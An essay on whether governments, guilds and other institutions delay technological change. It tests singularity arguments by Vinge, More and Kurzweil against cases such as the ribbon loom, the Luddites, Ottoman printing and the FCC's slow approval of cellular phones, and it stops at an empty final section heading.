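# Will Governments and Large Organisations Delay a Technological Singularity?

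## The claim that institutions will delay a singularity, and the first replies

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) makes technological progress far faster than any before it. Some critics of the idea doubt that anyone can build the machines it requires. Others accept that they can be built but doubt that progress would be so fast. They point out that, outside the laboratory, regulators ask for evidence, large organisations take years to change their habits, and voters object. This is called institutional resistance, which covers any action or inaction by governments, firms, professions or organised publics that delays a technology's arrival or spread.

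The first exchanges in this dispute took place between 1993 and 2005. Governments had little AI to regulate at the time, so both sides argued from economics and the history of other technologies.

### What is supposed to happen

The mechanism comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

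Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made "singularity" the usual word for it. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended. He argued by analogy that the change would be fast. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection lets them, while humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying things out in their heads. He thought machines that ran those mental trials at much higher speeds would outpace humans in the same way.

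Vinge also wrote, in passing, that without superhuman minds the world would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". So he accepted that societies can fail to absorb ordinary inventions, but he did not expect that limit to hold once something smarter than people was driving progress.

People use "singularity" in several ways. In *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis of the argument, Chalmers (2010) lists a loose sense (ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences), a very strict one (speed and intelligence go to infinity) and a core sense, which is Good's intelligence explosion. The important distinction for this dispute is between AI that improves itself and very fast change in the world at large. AI systems could improve one another inside a few buildings while hospitals, building sites and ministries carried on much as before. A government might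 slow change in hospitals without slowing the improvement of AI, or the reverse.

Vinge did little to keep these apart. In a mailing-list debate among Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), the economist Robin Hanson tried to get him to say exactly what he meant by "singularity", and gave up. Hanson complained that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when there are superhumans, and that his dramatic views about how soon and how fast were separate opinions, which he was not willing to defend at length. The complaint is fair, so the claim about speed needs its own argument.

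In later notes added to a reprint of his 1993 essay, *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2013) distinguished a "hard takeoff", in which the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff", which takes decades or perhaps more than a century. Legislatures can do little in a few hundred hours, but in a soft takeoff governments would have time to pass and revise many laws. Institutions can also act during the years of ordinary research and construction that come before even a hard takeoff.

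### More's surge

In 1998 Max More, a philosopher sympathetic to human enhancement, gave the fullest early statement of the objection. He was sure that human-level AI would come, but he doubted, first, that superintelligence would follow quickly. He pointed out that human scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not built anything smarter. A machine that thought like a human, only faster, would still have to run experiments and wait for the results, so he thought large improvements in intelligence might take years, decades or even centuries.

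His second doubt is the one that concerns institutions. Suppose that a superintelligence does appear, and suddenly. More's argument that the world would still change gradually runs roughly as follows:

1. To change the world drastically, a superintelligence needs plenty of money and the cooperation of others: people, companies and other machines.
2. It also has to turn its ideas into physical and organisational changes, which take time.
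3. The organisations it must work with are slower than it is, and they dominate the economy.
4. It will therefore work mostly at their pace, and speed up the whole economy only fractionally.
5. So progress will accelerate, but without a sudden break.

More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He cited computers as evidence: businesses had used them for decades before productivity clearly rose, because firms first had to reorganise their work around them.

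In More's argument, inertia causes the delay, without regulators forbidding anything or unions striking. This makes his case harder to dismiss, since inertia needs no political majority. But it also leaves the argument dependent on steps 1 and 2, and More allowed an exception to step 2, because physical change might not be slow if advanced robotics and molecular manufacturing arrived before the superintelligence. He also conceded that, while one or a few superintelligences would not accelerate things much, millions of fast minds working together would bring "impressively swift improvements". Since software is easy to copy, it is not obvious why there would be only a few.

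Some arithmetic helps to show how much a slow partner can do. Chalmers quotes a version of the runaway argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, who assumed that computing speed doubles with every two years of work *as the workers experience time*. Once machines do the work, the first doubling takes two years. The machines now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then six months, then three. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, which puts infinitely many doublings inside four years. (Chalmers notes that physics would step in well before infinity.)

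A bottleneck is a step that cannot be sped up and therefore limits the speed of the whole process. If each generation must wait an extra three months for a factory, a test or a permit, *n* doublings take 4(1 − 1/2ⁿ) + *n*/4 years. The first ten then need about six and a half years instead of just under four. The total never settles at a limit, because every further doubling takes at least three months, so there is no singularity in the strict sense. But speed would eventually double about every three months, or grow about sixteenfold in a year, which most people would still call an explosion. More's argument is therefore strong against infinite speed, but it works against enormous acceleration only if the slow steps are long, and he did not estimate their length.

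### What Vinge answered

Vinge replied to More and the other commentators later in 1998. On speed, he told More briefly that he had already given his reason for expecting a superfast transition, and that he hoped for a slow one, which would be much safer. Finney and colleagues quote this reason in their exchange, which is that people are building devices that run simulations faster than the brain's hardware can, and that the speedup might look almost vertical from the human side.

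This partly answers More's point about experiments. A machine that can simulate bridge designs does not have to build each one to test it. But a simulation can replace an experiment only where someone already knows the relevant laws well enough to program them, and in 1998 that was a distant prospect for, say, the effect of a new drug on the human body. The reply does not address More's points about money and cooperation.

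Vinge came closer to those in his reply to Gregory Benford, a physicist and novelist. Benford held that something always resists a runaway process, and that anyone who raced ahead would still depend on the rest of humanity for physical power. Vinge found it plausible that superhuman beings would soon have their own infrastructure and would not especially need those left behind. If Vinge is right, step 1 of More's argument fails. But this depends heavily on how soon they could have that infrastructure. Power stations and chip factories need land, suppliers and usually permission, so a superintelligence that wanted to be free of slow human organisations would have to go through them at least once.

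Vinge also considered incumbents, meaning firms, professions or office holders whose income or power rests on the existing technology. Anders Sandberg, another commentator, had asked how technologies spread between rich and poor regions. Vinge observed that advanced regions had sometimes fallen behind because they were reluctant to scrap expensive old equipment. He did not expect this to matter much over the following thirty years, because he thought new technologies would be so superior and so easy to install that people would have to adopt them, even if the owners of the old infrastructure saw this as a disaster. That may be right, but those owners would have good reason to lobby against the new technologies, and Vinge did not discuss what would happen if they succeeded.

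In September 1998 he ranked the outcomes he thought most likely. The first was a very hard takeoff. The second was that no singularity would happen, because programmers would never learn to manage the complexity of large software. He did not list a halt by governments.

The most useful exchange that month was between Hanson and Hal Finney, another member of the list. Finney suggested that laboratories might one day produce ideas far faster than society could absorb them, so that some people would push ahead while others hung back. Hanson answered that there had always been more ideas than anyone could put into practice, and that the rate at which people could absorb changes had long been one limit on growth.

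Hanson's answer raises a problem for both sides. People who expect institutions to delay a singularity cannot cite the slow absorption of new ideas as a new constraint, because past growth rates already reflect it. But if slow absorption has always been what limits growth, a large increase in new ideas might not raise the growth rate very much.

### Kurzweil on regulators and slow institutions

The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the subject to a wide audience with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He argued that the price-performance of computing had improved exponentially for over a century, and that this improvement would continue and drive progress in many other areas. One chapter responds to his critics. Alan's *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)* reprints much of that chapter, including the replies to two criticisms about institutions.

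One criticism is that government regulation will slow and eventually stop the acceleration of technology. Kurzweil called regulation a vital issue but wrote that it had no measurable effect on the trends in his book, which all took place under extensive regulation. He wrote that only a worldwide totalitarian state could keep the economic forces behind technical progress from growing.

The other criticism came from Joel Cutcher-Gershenfeld, a research scientist at MIT, who argued that institutions created to solve problems later become obstacles themselves. He gave the example of American political machines such as New York's Tammany Hall, which let more people into politics than rule by landed gentry had, but relied on patronage. The civil service replaced patronage with merit, then became a barrier to innovation. Kurzweil replied that exponential progress has always had to contend with conservative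 institutions. He also argued that innovators find ways around institutions, which becomes easier as technology decentralises and individuals can act for themselves, and that people who prefer the old ways do not stop early adopters from establishing new ones.

He offered three main examples, and each is a claim that one can check.

- **Stem cells.** The US government was restricting funds for research on embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any tissue of the body. Kurzweil held that the controversy had only accelerated other routes to the same goal, such as turning skin cells directly into other cell types. Embryonic work had also moved ahead, with a new centre at Harvard and a three-billion-dollar bond issue in California.
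- **Genetically modified crops.** Most crops in the United States were already genetically modified, he wrote, Asian countries were adopting them aggressively, and even Europe was beginning to approve such foods. (Two decades later European farmers still grow almost none.)
- **Internet telephony.** Calls over the internet were in the process of bypassing "the entire thicket of communications regulations", though American regulators had by then shielded a telephone monopoly for much of the twentieth century.

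Kurzweil was partly right about stem cells, as another route did open quickly. President George W. Bush limited federal money in August 2001 to embryonic cell lines that already existed, and President Barack Obama lifted the limit in March 2009. In between, Shinya Yamanaka's group in Kyoto turned mouse skin cells into cells very like embryonic stem cells, and in 2007 his group and one in Wisconsin did the same with human cells. Yamanaka shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2012.

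It is much less clear that the controversy *accelerated* it. Yamanaka worked in Japan, where American funding rules did not apply, and he found his method by testing genes that earlier studies of embryonic stem cells had identified, so more embryonic research might have produced the substitute sooner. American scientists could not spend federal grants on new embryonic lines for more than seven years. Alan also quotes a January 2020 remark in which Kurzweil said that ethical debates had not delayed any of these technologies by even one week. If he meant to include stem cells, as he did when he used the same image of stones in a stream in 2005, the remark is false for the laboratories that depended on federal money.

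His general claim has a different weakness. The trends in question are mostly in information technology, especially in how much computing a given sum buys. Faster chips don't need an agency's approval the way new drugs do. Smooth progress in a field that regulators mostly left alone is weak evidence about fields they regulate closely, or about what would happen to computing if they began to regulate it closely.

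Kurzweil also wrote that unnecessary restrictions on crops are temporary but can worsen the suffering of millions. This concedes more than he seems to have noticed, because a restriction that worsens suffering has had an effect. His position is consistent only if such restrictions harm the people who go without the technology but don't slow progress in the laboratory, which is a narrower claim than the one he set out to defend.

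### The argument from competition

Kurzweil assumed that economic forces would beat any government short of a world tyranny. Vinge had given a reason in 1993. He wrote that if the singularity can happen, it will, even if every government in the world understands the threat and is "in deadly fear of it". Each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids the advance only ensures that someone else gets it first.

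This is the strongest of the early replies, because it explains why resistance might fail even when it is popular and its backers are competent. The reply holds only if a rival is able to go ahead and the rivals cannot strike a bargain that each can check the others are keeping. Vinge asserted the second condition more than he argued for it. Governments all in deadly fear of the same thing would have a strong motive to bargain, and their success would depend on how easily one of them could cheat undetected.

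The argument also doesn't establish when the technology would arrive. Suppose a ban stops work in the leading country, and its closest rival is five years behind. If the rival continues at its old pace, the technology arrives five years late, even though competition has defeated the ban. The delay would be longer if the rival had been relying on the leader's published results.

Vinge was wary of arguments this neat. When Yudkowsky told him that the singularity was both good and nearly inevitable, Vinge replied that he found this view attractive, but that many of the most successful ideologies had combined the same two claims, whether or not they were true. Kurzweil's chapter also presents the singularity as both good and nearly inevitable.

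### Delay, diffusion and the missing comparison

Much of this early debate goes past its target because the participants run together things that come apart.

Delaying a technology is different from preventing it. A delay is the time between the date when something happens and the earlier date when it would have happened without resistance. If a treaty moved superhuman AI from 2030 to 2050, Vinge would still be right that it could not be prevented, but the treaty would have delayed it by twenty years. Chalmers concludes that superintelligence will come "absent defeaters", and he counts active prevention among the defeaters. But he allows centuries for the first human-level AI to appear and decades for each step after that, so a twenty-year delay is consistent with his argument, though it would matter to anyone making plans for 2035. Similarly, a moratorium, which is a formal and usually temporary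 halt on an activity or on permits for it, can cause a delay even if it later ends.

Frontier development, which extends what the best existing systems can do, also differs from diffusion, the spread of an existing technology into use. In More's own example, businesses took decades to get much out of their computers, while chips kept getting faster. Slow adoption by customers does not necessarily slow the laboratories, but it can contribute to a slowdown if the laboratories depend on customers' money. A limit on compute, the computing power used to train or run AI systems, could affect the laboratories directly, whereas a rule that only a licensed doctor may sign a diagnosis affects diffusion.

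Measuring how much a barrier has delayed progress is much harder than showing that the barrier exists. Kurzweil expected that in the 2020s people would routinely have nanobots, microscopic robots, in their bloodstreams, but they do not. Medical regulators would certainly have demanded years of trials, but nobody has yet brought them such a machine to approve, so they have caused roughly none of the delay so far. Attributing a delay to an institution requires an estimate of the unhindered pace, the speed of progress without the barrier in question. Nobody can observe that pace directly. The usual substitutes are a similar place without the rule, or the same field before the rule came in. Both can mislead, since places differ in more than their rules, and a field may slow down because its easy problems have run out.

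## Guilds, machine breakers and rulers before 1850

Vinge argued that a country that forbids an advance only leaves it to others. Early modern Europe is a good test of this because hundreds of towns and princes set their own rules for the same trades. Historians can compare when one town banned a machine with when it appeared in another.

### How a guild could stop a loom

A craft guild was a local association of the masters in one trade. A charter from the town or the ruler gave the members the sole right to practise that trade there.

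Entry rules limited the number of masters and sometimes the size of each workshop. In 1233 the German town of Stendal allowed each of its weavers at most two spindles and charged three solidi per spindle on entry, according to the Medieval Sourcebook's *The Regulations of the Weavers' Gild of Stendal, 1233*. *The Economics of Guilds*, by the economic historian Sheilagh Ogilvie (2014), also describes guilds that lobbied against new devices, forbade their members to adopt new processes, and boycotted goods and workers from places that used forbidden techniques. Guilds needed the authorities to enforce these restrictions, and paid for the help with taxes, loans and bribes.

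Other rules slowed innovation unintentionally. Minimum prices protected masters from cheap competitors, but also stopped anyone who found a cheaper method from winning customers by charging less.

The ribbon loom met most of these obstacles. It wove several ribbons at once, while a traditional hand loom wove only one. The historian S. R. Epstein (1998) writes in *Craft Guilds, Apprenticeship, and Technological Change in Preindustrial Europe* that it was up to eight times as productive. Danzig suppressed it around 1579. According to a story printed in Venice in 1636, which may well be legend, Danzig's mayor feared that the loom would put workmen on the streets and ordered the inventor's secret murder.

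Holland granted a patent on the loom in 1604, and the loom reached London around 1614. Silk dealers and the larger master weavers promoted it there, but small masters and journeymen (trained workers who were not yet masters) fiercely opposed it. According to the Historisches Museum Basel, Basel's weavers rebuilt a Dutch design around 1670 and finally gained an edge over their French competitors. Cottagers in the countryside worked the looms.

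Opponents of the loom had more success in much of Germany. Karl Marx reports in *Capital* (1867) that the emperor banned it throughout Germany in 1685 and renewed the ban in 1719, that Hamburg's senate had one burned in public, and that Saxony did not openly allow it until 1765, about 160 years after the Dutch patent. Yet the suppression in Danzig delayed the loom's first appearance elsewhere by at most 25 years, and only if the Danzig machine worked and nobody else was ready to build one. In the terms of the AI dispute, resistance greatly slowed diffusion in particular places but did little to slow the frontier.

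### Ogilvie and Epstein on what guilds did

Historians disagree about whether the ribbon loom was typical. Ogilvie argues that guilds mainly protected their members' rents, meaning income above what they could have earned under competition. Epstein argued that the main purpose of guilds was training, and that they spread new techniques as a by-product.

Epstein argues that guilds enforced the bargain between masters and apprentices on both sides. A master recovered the expense of years of teaching only if the boy stayed once he had become useful, and the boy's family needed some assurance that the master would really teach him. The skilled workers that guilds produced then travelled and took techniques with them.

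He also thought guilds were bad at blocking innovation. Inspectors could examine a finished cloth but could seldom see how the weaver had made it, so new processes went undetected. Many artisans never joined a guild. In Vienna in 1736, only 32 per cent of more than 10,000 masters belonged to one. Some artisans had good reasons to resist. Makers of fine cloth refused the early fulling mill, which pounded cloth to thicken it, because it damaged their fabric, and they accepted it once someone had improved it. Sometimes the state blocked innovation. In Languedoc in 1728, royal cloth inspectors destroyed new machinery that artisans had devised.

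In *Can We Rehabilitate the Guilds?*, an earlier paper aimed largely at Epstein, Ogilvie argues that if guilds were too weak to enforce harmful rules, they were also too weak to enforce helpful ones. She adds that masters would hardly have spent money fighting a technique that did not work. She also points to apprenticeships that private contracts and ordinary courts enforced without any guild. Around 1800, about 90 per cent of the people in the West Riding of Yorkshire's woollen and worsted trades had never served an apprenticeship, and the region was among the most successful textile producers in Europe.

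Her best evidence comes from comparing places where guilds had more or less power. In Normandy by 1782, 85 per cent of cotton manufacturing was in small enclaves outside guild control. The machines of the Industrial Revolution spread first in English towns that had no guilds, such as Manchester and Birmingham. In German-speaking Europe, English textile machinery arrived first in Saxony, whose rulers had long weakened the guilds, and in the Rhineland, where an entrepreneur who met guild opposition could get a factory permit from a neighbouring state.

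Ogilvie is probably right about the net effect of guilds, although these comparisons do not fully settle the matter, because guilds may have been weak in places that were going to grow anyway. Epstein's figures are weaker evidence. He cites an estimate that labour productivity in high-quality woollens under guild control rose by about 240 per cent between the late thirteenth and the seventeenth centuries, but that is roughly a third of one per cent a year. The estimate also compares guild industries with their own past, so it does not show how fast they would have improved without guilds.

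The two agree that a guild could keep a technique out only with political backing, a point that matters more for the question of delay. Epstein notes that guilds were also divided, since wealthier masters could afford new machines and poorer ones feared them. Caracausi (2024), in *Between Innovation and Resistance*, similarly finds that in Italian ribbon making a guild's acceptance of innovation depended on its particular privileges, and that sharing the profits among members was vital to the process. To judge whether an incumbent group will cause delay, one therefore has to ask what its members stand to gain and why a ruler would take their side.

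### Why a ruler might block a machine

*Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development* (2000), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, questions the explanation that rulers block new techniques to protect people who would lose income. A better technique increases total output, and a group powerful enough to block it could usually allow it and tax the proceeds instead, which would leave the group richer than before. An expected loss of income is therefore a poor reason for the powerful to block it.

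Their own explanation is that rulers block what threatens their *power*. New industries create rich outsiders and gather workers in towns, and both can make a government easier to overthrow. A promise of compensation from the winners would not solve this, because the ruler could not enforce it after losing office.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose holding office is worth 100 to a ruler who is otherwise secure, and railways would add 5 in tax revenue. He is better off blocking them if they raise his risk of losing office by more than about five percentage points. The railways might be worth far more than 5 to the country as a whole, but most of that gain would not affect his decision.

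*Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006), by the same two economists, predicts which rulers will block change. An entrenched ruler allows it because he has little to fear from it. A ruler with strong competitors also allows it, since he is likely to lose office if he doesn't. The rulers likely to block change are those in between, who face little competition but could lose their position if society changed. A threat from abroad makes blocking less attractive, because a backward country may lose a war. The paper's main examples of blocking are the Habsburg and Russian monarchies, which held back railways and factories in the early nineteenth century. Russia changed course after its defeat in the Crimean War.

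### Why he might fail

A second theory explains resistance by competition between cities and states. In *The Lever of Riches* (1990), the economic historian Joel Mokyr discusses the observation that no society has stayed at the forefront of technology for long. He suggests that successful techniques create groups with a stake in opposing the next ones. Europe as a whole kept advancing because it had many governments, so when one centre grew conservative, another took over.

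Klaus Desmet and Stephen Parente turned part of this idea into an economic model. The version they published with Avner Greif, *Spatial Competition, Innovation and Institutions* (2020), runs roughly as follows:

1. A guild that supplies a captive market can ban a cheaper technique and keep its income, because customers have nowhere else to go.
2. If a nearby town adopts the technique, that town can sell the same goods for less.
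3. Customers switch, so the guild loses income even though everyone at home obeys its ban.
4. Once enough rival towns are close enough, blocking no longer pays and the guild stops resisting.

They use the model to explain why England industrialised long before China, where craftsmen's organisations faced less competition from neighbouring cities. An earlier paper by Desmet and Parente, *Resistance to Technology Adoption* (2014), links resistance to the size of the market. In a small market, nobody can recover the fixed cost of a new machine, so workers have no reason to organise against it. In a medium-sized market, the machine would be profitable, but workers can still block it. In a large market, the profits are big enough to overcome their resistance. Resistance should therefore rise and then fall as markets grow, and the two economists found this pattern in data on Italian guilds from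 the fourteenth to the nineteenth century.

The ribbon loom fits the competition theory fairly well, but the German duchy of Württemberg, which Ogilvie studied, does not. Between 1619 and 1621 an Italian merchant invited by the prince tried to introduce French and Dutch techniques for worsted cloth there. Local guilds of merchants, dyers and weavers opposed him so vehemently that he left and refused to come back. Dutch and English producers adopted what the Württemberg guilds rejected, yet those guilds survived for centuries because trade barriers, transport costs and political coercion protected their markets.

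Step 2 of the model therefore depends on goods that can cross the border, so it works badly where a government can keep them out or where the product is a local service. The step also does not specify how long this takes, and in Württemberg it took longer than a working lifetime. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) apply the same reasoning to AI in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, arguing that blocking AI-driven growth would generally require lasting global coordination.

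### Britain sides with the machines

British workers could appeal to both law and custom. A statute of the 1550s banned gig mills, machines that raised the nap on woollen cloth. The croppers, who finished cloth by hand, asked Parliament to enforce the ban, but Parliament suspended the old woollen laws from 1803 and repealed them in 1809. It had made wrecking a mill a capital crime in 1769. After riots in Lancashire in 1779, local magistrates resolved that destroying the machines would only transfer them to another country, to the harm of British trade. Mokyr quotes this resolution, in which the magistrates made the competition theory's argument two centuries before economists did.

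The Luddites began breaking machines in Nottinghamshire in 1811. The stocking frames they smashed there were an old design, dating from 1589, and the knitters complained mainly about pay and shoddy goods. In Yorkshire, though, croppers attacked the gig mills and shearing frames that were replacing them, and crowds in Lancashire attacked power looms.

The British government sent about 12,000 troops against the Luddites. Eric Hobsbawm remarked in *The Machine Breakers* (1952) that this force was larger than the army Wellington took to the Iberian Peninsula in 1808. Parliament made frame breaking punishable by death in 1812, and 17 men were hanged in January 1813 after trials before a special court at York.

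The Yorkshire Luddites delayed the machines only slightly, if at all. According to contemporary figures in E. P. Thompson's *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963), the number of gig mills in the county rose from 5 to 72 between 1806 and 1817, and the number of shears driven by machinery rose from 100 to 1,462.

Both theories can explain why the state acted as it did, so we cannot use the episode to determine which is right. The landowners who ran Parliament were secure enough not to fear manufacturers, and Britain was at war with a rival that wanted its industries.

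The next large outbreak, in 1830, had a different result. Farm labourers across southern and eastern England rioted under the name of another invented leader, Captain Swing. Many destroyed the threshing machines that had taken away their winter work of threshing by hand.

In *Rage against the Machines* (2020), Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth tested whether threshing machines caused the unrest. Nobody had counted the machines at the time, so they searched regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned one and assigned each machine to a parish. They then compared these locations with records of about 3,000 incidents between 1830 and 1832. Riots were roughly twice as likely in parishes with an advertised machine.

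That alone does not prove much, because farmers might have bought machines where they already got on badly with their workers. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type, which labour relations could not affect. Heavy soils suited wheat, and the early machines worked best on wheat. Parishes whose soil favoured the machines had more riots. The effect was weaker where labourers could find other work, and stronger where enclosure (the conversion of common land into private farms) had made them poorer. The method assumes that heavy soil led to riots only through the machines. This is open to some doubt, since wheat districts may have differed in other ways, such as how much work they offered in winter.

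The study explains why people resisted but does not measure what the resistance achieved. The best source on that is still *Captain Swing* (1969), by Hobsbawm and George Rudé. The courts hanged 19 people and sentenced about 500 to transportation to Australia. Yet Hobsbawm and Rudé concluded that the threshing machines did not return on the old scale, which made this the most effective machine breaking of the century.

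This was partly because many farmers were half-hearted about the machines. Labour was cheap, and local ratepayers had to support men who were out of work. Some magistrates advised farmers to give the machines up, until the Home Secretary reprimanded them. The national government defeated the rioters, but they won some concessions from employers who had little to lose by making them.

### The ban on exporting machines

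Britain defended machines at home but tried to keep them from other countries. Epstein dates English worry about losing technical secrets to around 1715. An act of 1719 made it a crime to recruit skilled artisans for work abroad, and further acts between 1750 and the 1780s banned the export of textile tools and machines, as well as drawings and models. Parliament let artisans leave freely from 1824, began to license some machinery exports in 1825, and lifted the rest of the ban in 1843.

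The ban was meant to slow other countries down, so it is a direct test of whether one state can hold back the spread of technology. *Damming the Flood* (David Jeremy, 1977) describes how people evaded it. Merchants shipped machines in pieces among other goods, and customs officers struggled to recognise the parts. Mechanics were even harder to control because they could carry designs in their heads.

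Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton-spinning mill at Cromford in Derbyshire in 1771. Johann Gottfried Brügelmann had a copy running near Düsseldorf by about 1784, some 13 years later, and named it Cromford. Samuel Slater, who had served his apprenticeship with a partner of Arkwright's, sailed for America in 1789 without declaring his trade. By the end of 1790, about 19 years after Arkwright's mill opened, he had machines spinning in Rhode Island.

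Even those figures overstate what the law achieved. Slater's backers in Rhode Island already owned spinning machines built on Arkwright's principles, but could not get them to work properly. They lacked someone who knew how, and such people would have been scarce in America even without the ban. This supports Epstein's view that techniques travelled mainly with skilled workers, whoever had trained them. The ban may have added some years to the delay by making emigration risky, but a rival with money and a few informed migrants could catch up within two decades, while the ban was still in force.

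### Printing in Ottoman Turkish

The longest supposed delay of the period was to printing in the Ottoman Empire. Johannes Gutenberg was printing in Mainz by the 1450s. Jewish refugees from Spain ran a Hebrew press in Constantinople by about 1500, and Armenian and Greek presses followed. But no press in the empire printed a book in Ottoman Turkish, which used the Arabic script, until 1729, two years after the sultan authorised İbrahim Müteferrika to set up a press.

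*The Political Economy of Mass Printing* (Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin, 2012) offers a version of the political-losers theory. A ruler can collect taxes more cheaply if his subjects think he has a right to rule. Ottoman sultans got much of this legitimacy from religious authorities, whose standing rested partly on controlling how people acquired religious learning. Mass printing would have weakened that control and made taxes harder to collect. Gunpowder weapons posed no such danger, and the Ottomans adopted them quickly. European rulers depended less on the Church by the time printing arrived. By the eighteenth century the sultan had found other sources of support, so he could allow printing, though Müteferrika's permission still excluded religious books.

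The contrast with gunpowder is the best part of this argument, since it rules out a general Ottoman dislike of new things. But the theory also depends on sultans having held printing back. Many histories say that Bayezid II banned it in the 1480s, on pain of death, and that Selim I renewed the ban in 1515. In *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017), Kathryn Schwartz found no text of either decree and traced the story to European writers, among them the French traveller André Thevet, who published his account in 1584. A surviving decree from 1588 protected merchants who imported books printed in Arabic script.

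Schwartz also objects to the assumption that every society with access to a press must have wanted one. Scribes already supplied Ottoman readers with books, and a printer needed many buyers for the same title to recover the cost of type and paper. European printers also sought privileges from their rulers, so Müteferrika's request for permission does not prove that there was a ban.

Events after 1727 support her doubts. If a ban had held back a large demand for some 240 years, many books should have appeared once it ended. But Müteferrika's press issued only 17 titles before he died in the 1740s, and then stood idle for most of the next four decades. The restriction on religious books, which might have sold best, explains some of this. Even so, nobody has shown how much of the 270-odd years between Gutenberg's press and Müteferrika's was due to the sultans.

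## Telephone and computer networks in the United States and the Soviet Union

Kurzweil's evidence that regulation does not slow technology came mostly from the falling price of computing. But people benefit from cheap chips through products such as mobile phones and computer networks, which depended on telephone companies and the governments that regulated or owned those companies. If institutions do delay technology, the delay should be easiest to find in the history of these products.

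### The American mobile phone, 1947 to 1983

AT&T ran most of the American telephone system as a regulated monopoly until 1984. The company began offering calls from cars in St Louis in June 1946, according to Farley's *Mobile telephone history*. One powerful transmitter covered a whole city, so each call occupied a radio channel throughout the city. American Heritage's *Cell Phone Revolution* reports that most systems could not take more than 250 subscribers without becoming unbearably crowded.

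Donald Ring, an engineer at AT&T's research arm, Bell Labs, outlined a solution in a company memo in December 1947. He proposed dividing the city into small cells, each with its own low-power transmitter. Neighbouring cells would use different frequencies, but cells further apart could reuse them. Equipment would pass a call from cell to cell as the car moved. An operator who needed more capacity could split the cells. Halving their radius gives about four times as many cells, and so about four times as many calls on the same frequencies.

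AT&T could not start a mobile telephone service without radio frequencies, and only the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and telephones, could grant them. Reason's *We Could Have Had Cellphones Four Decades Earlier*, which is hostile to the agency, reports that the FCC turned AT&T down in 1947 because it put other services ahead of "convenience or luxury". AT&T asked again in 1958, also without success. The FCC had given television far more spectrum than broadcasters used. In 1952 the agency planned for 2,002 stations, but only 603 were on the air ten years later, and the broadcasters fought to keep the empty channels.

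The FCC reopened the question in 1968. The table follows the chronology in Davis's case study *Cellular Mobile Telephone Services*, written with help from people who had worked on AT&T's system. Radio spectrum is measured in megahertz (MHz), and one television channel takes up 6 MHz.

| Dates | Who had to decide | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–70 | FCC | Whether to take channels 70 to 83 from television. It did, and proposed 64 MHz for cellular service. |
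| 1970–71 | AT&T | How the system should work. It filed a design in December 1971. |
| 1972–75 | FCC | Who could use the frequencies. It chose one operator per city with 40 MHz, at first only a telephone company, then any qualified carrier. |
| 1975–76 | Federal appeals court | Whether that plan was lawful. The court upheld it. |
| 1975–77 | FCC | Whether AT&T could build a trial system in Chicago. It took 20 months to agree. |
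| 1980–82 | FCC | Whether to allow competition. It chose two operators per city with 20 MHz each. |
| 1982–83 | FCC and applicants | Who got the licences. Service began in Chicago on 13 October 1983. |

Several incumbents helped to stretch this out. Motorola sold two-way radios to taxi firms and other private users, and wanted the frequencies for them. Small mobile telephone companies that competed with AT&T feared that cellular service would ruin them, and it was they who took the FCC to court. (Motorola later became one of the world's largest makers of mobile phones, so it had misjudged its own interest.)

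The FCC also faced a dilemma. AT&T argued that a single operator would use the frequencies more efficiently, while its rivals replied that this would extend its monopoly. AT&T estimated that cutting each system from 64 to 20 MHz would raise the cost per user, excluding the phone, from about $650 to about $1,600. The long argument therefore led to some competition, but at a higher cost per user. When the FCC settled on two operators in April 1981, Fogarty (1981) wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Joseph R. Fogarty* that the service was critically needed immediately, but it didn't open until two and a half years later.

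### How much of the wait was regulatory

Thirty-six years passed between Ring's memo and commercial service, but the FCC did not cause all of that delay. According to IEEE-USA InSight, the technology to carry out Ring's scheme did not exist in 1947 and was barely ready twenty years later. Engel helped to design the system at Bell Labs in the late 1960s. He recalls in *The Early History of Cellular Telephone* that a mobile radio then needed a separate crystal in a small heated oven for every channel, and a cellular phone would have to reach 800 channels. The first microprocessors and the circuits that could replace the crystals were still in the laboratory.

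Earlier access to frequencies might have encouraged earlier research. IEEE (2025) notes that Bell Labs developed a practical system after the FCC opened up the television band. Still, AT&T could hardly have made the microprocessor arrive much sooner, and before about 1970 the service would have had to wait for the electronics it needed.

Engel blames the FCC for a "thirteen year delay" that he says happened only in the United States, while Scandinavia and Japan quickly put the Bell design to use. The launch dates suggest a shorter delay. Japan's public telephone corporation opened a cellular service in Tokyo in December 1979, and Sweden and Norway followed in 1981 with a system that Nordic engineers had been planning since 1969. The United States was about four years behind Japan and two behind Scandinavia. Japan and the Scandinavian countries had state telephone monopolies, so they could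 avoid the fight over licences, but Japan still took eight years to launch its service after Bell Labs published its design.

State monopolies can be slow for reasons of their own, so Japan may have launched later than it could have without any hindrance. AT&T's trial in Chicago provides a second check, since it served paying customers from January 1979, almost five years before the commercial launch. Without the 20-month wait for a permit, it might have started serving them in 1977. Even after allowing a year or so to build a full commercial system, that leaves a regulatory delay of about five years. A ten-year delay is possible, but only if a US launch was feasible in 1973, six years before Japan's.

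### What the delay cost

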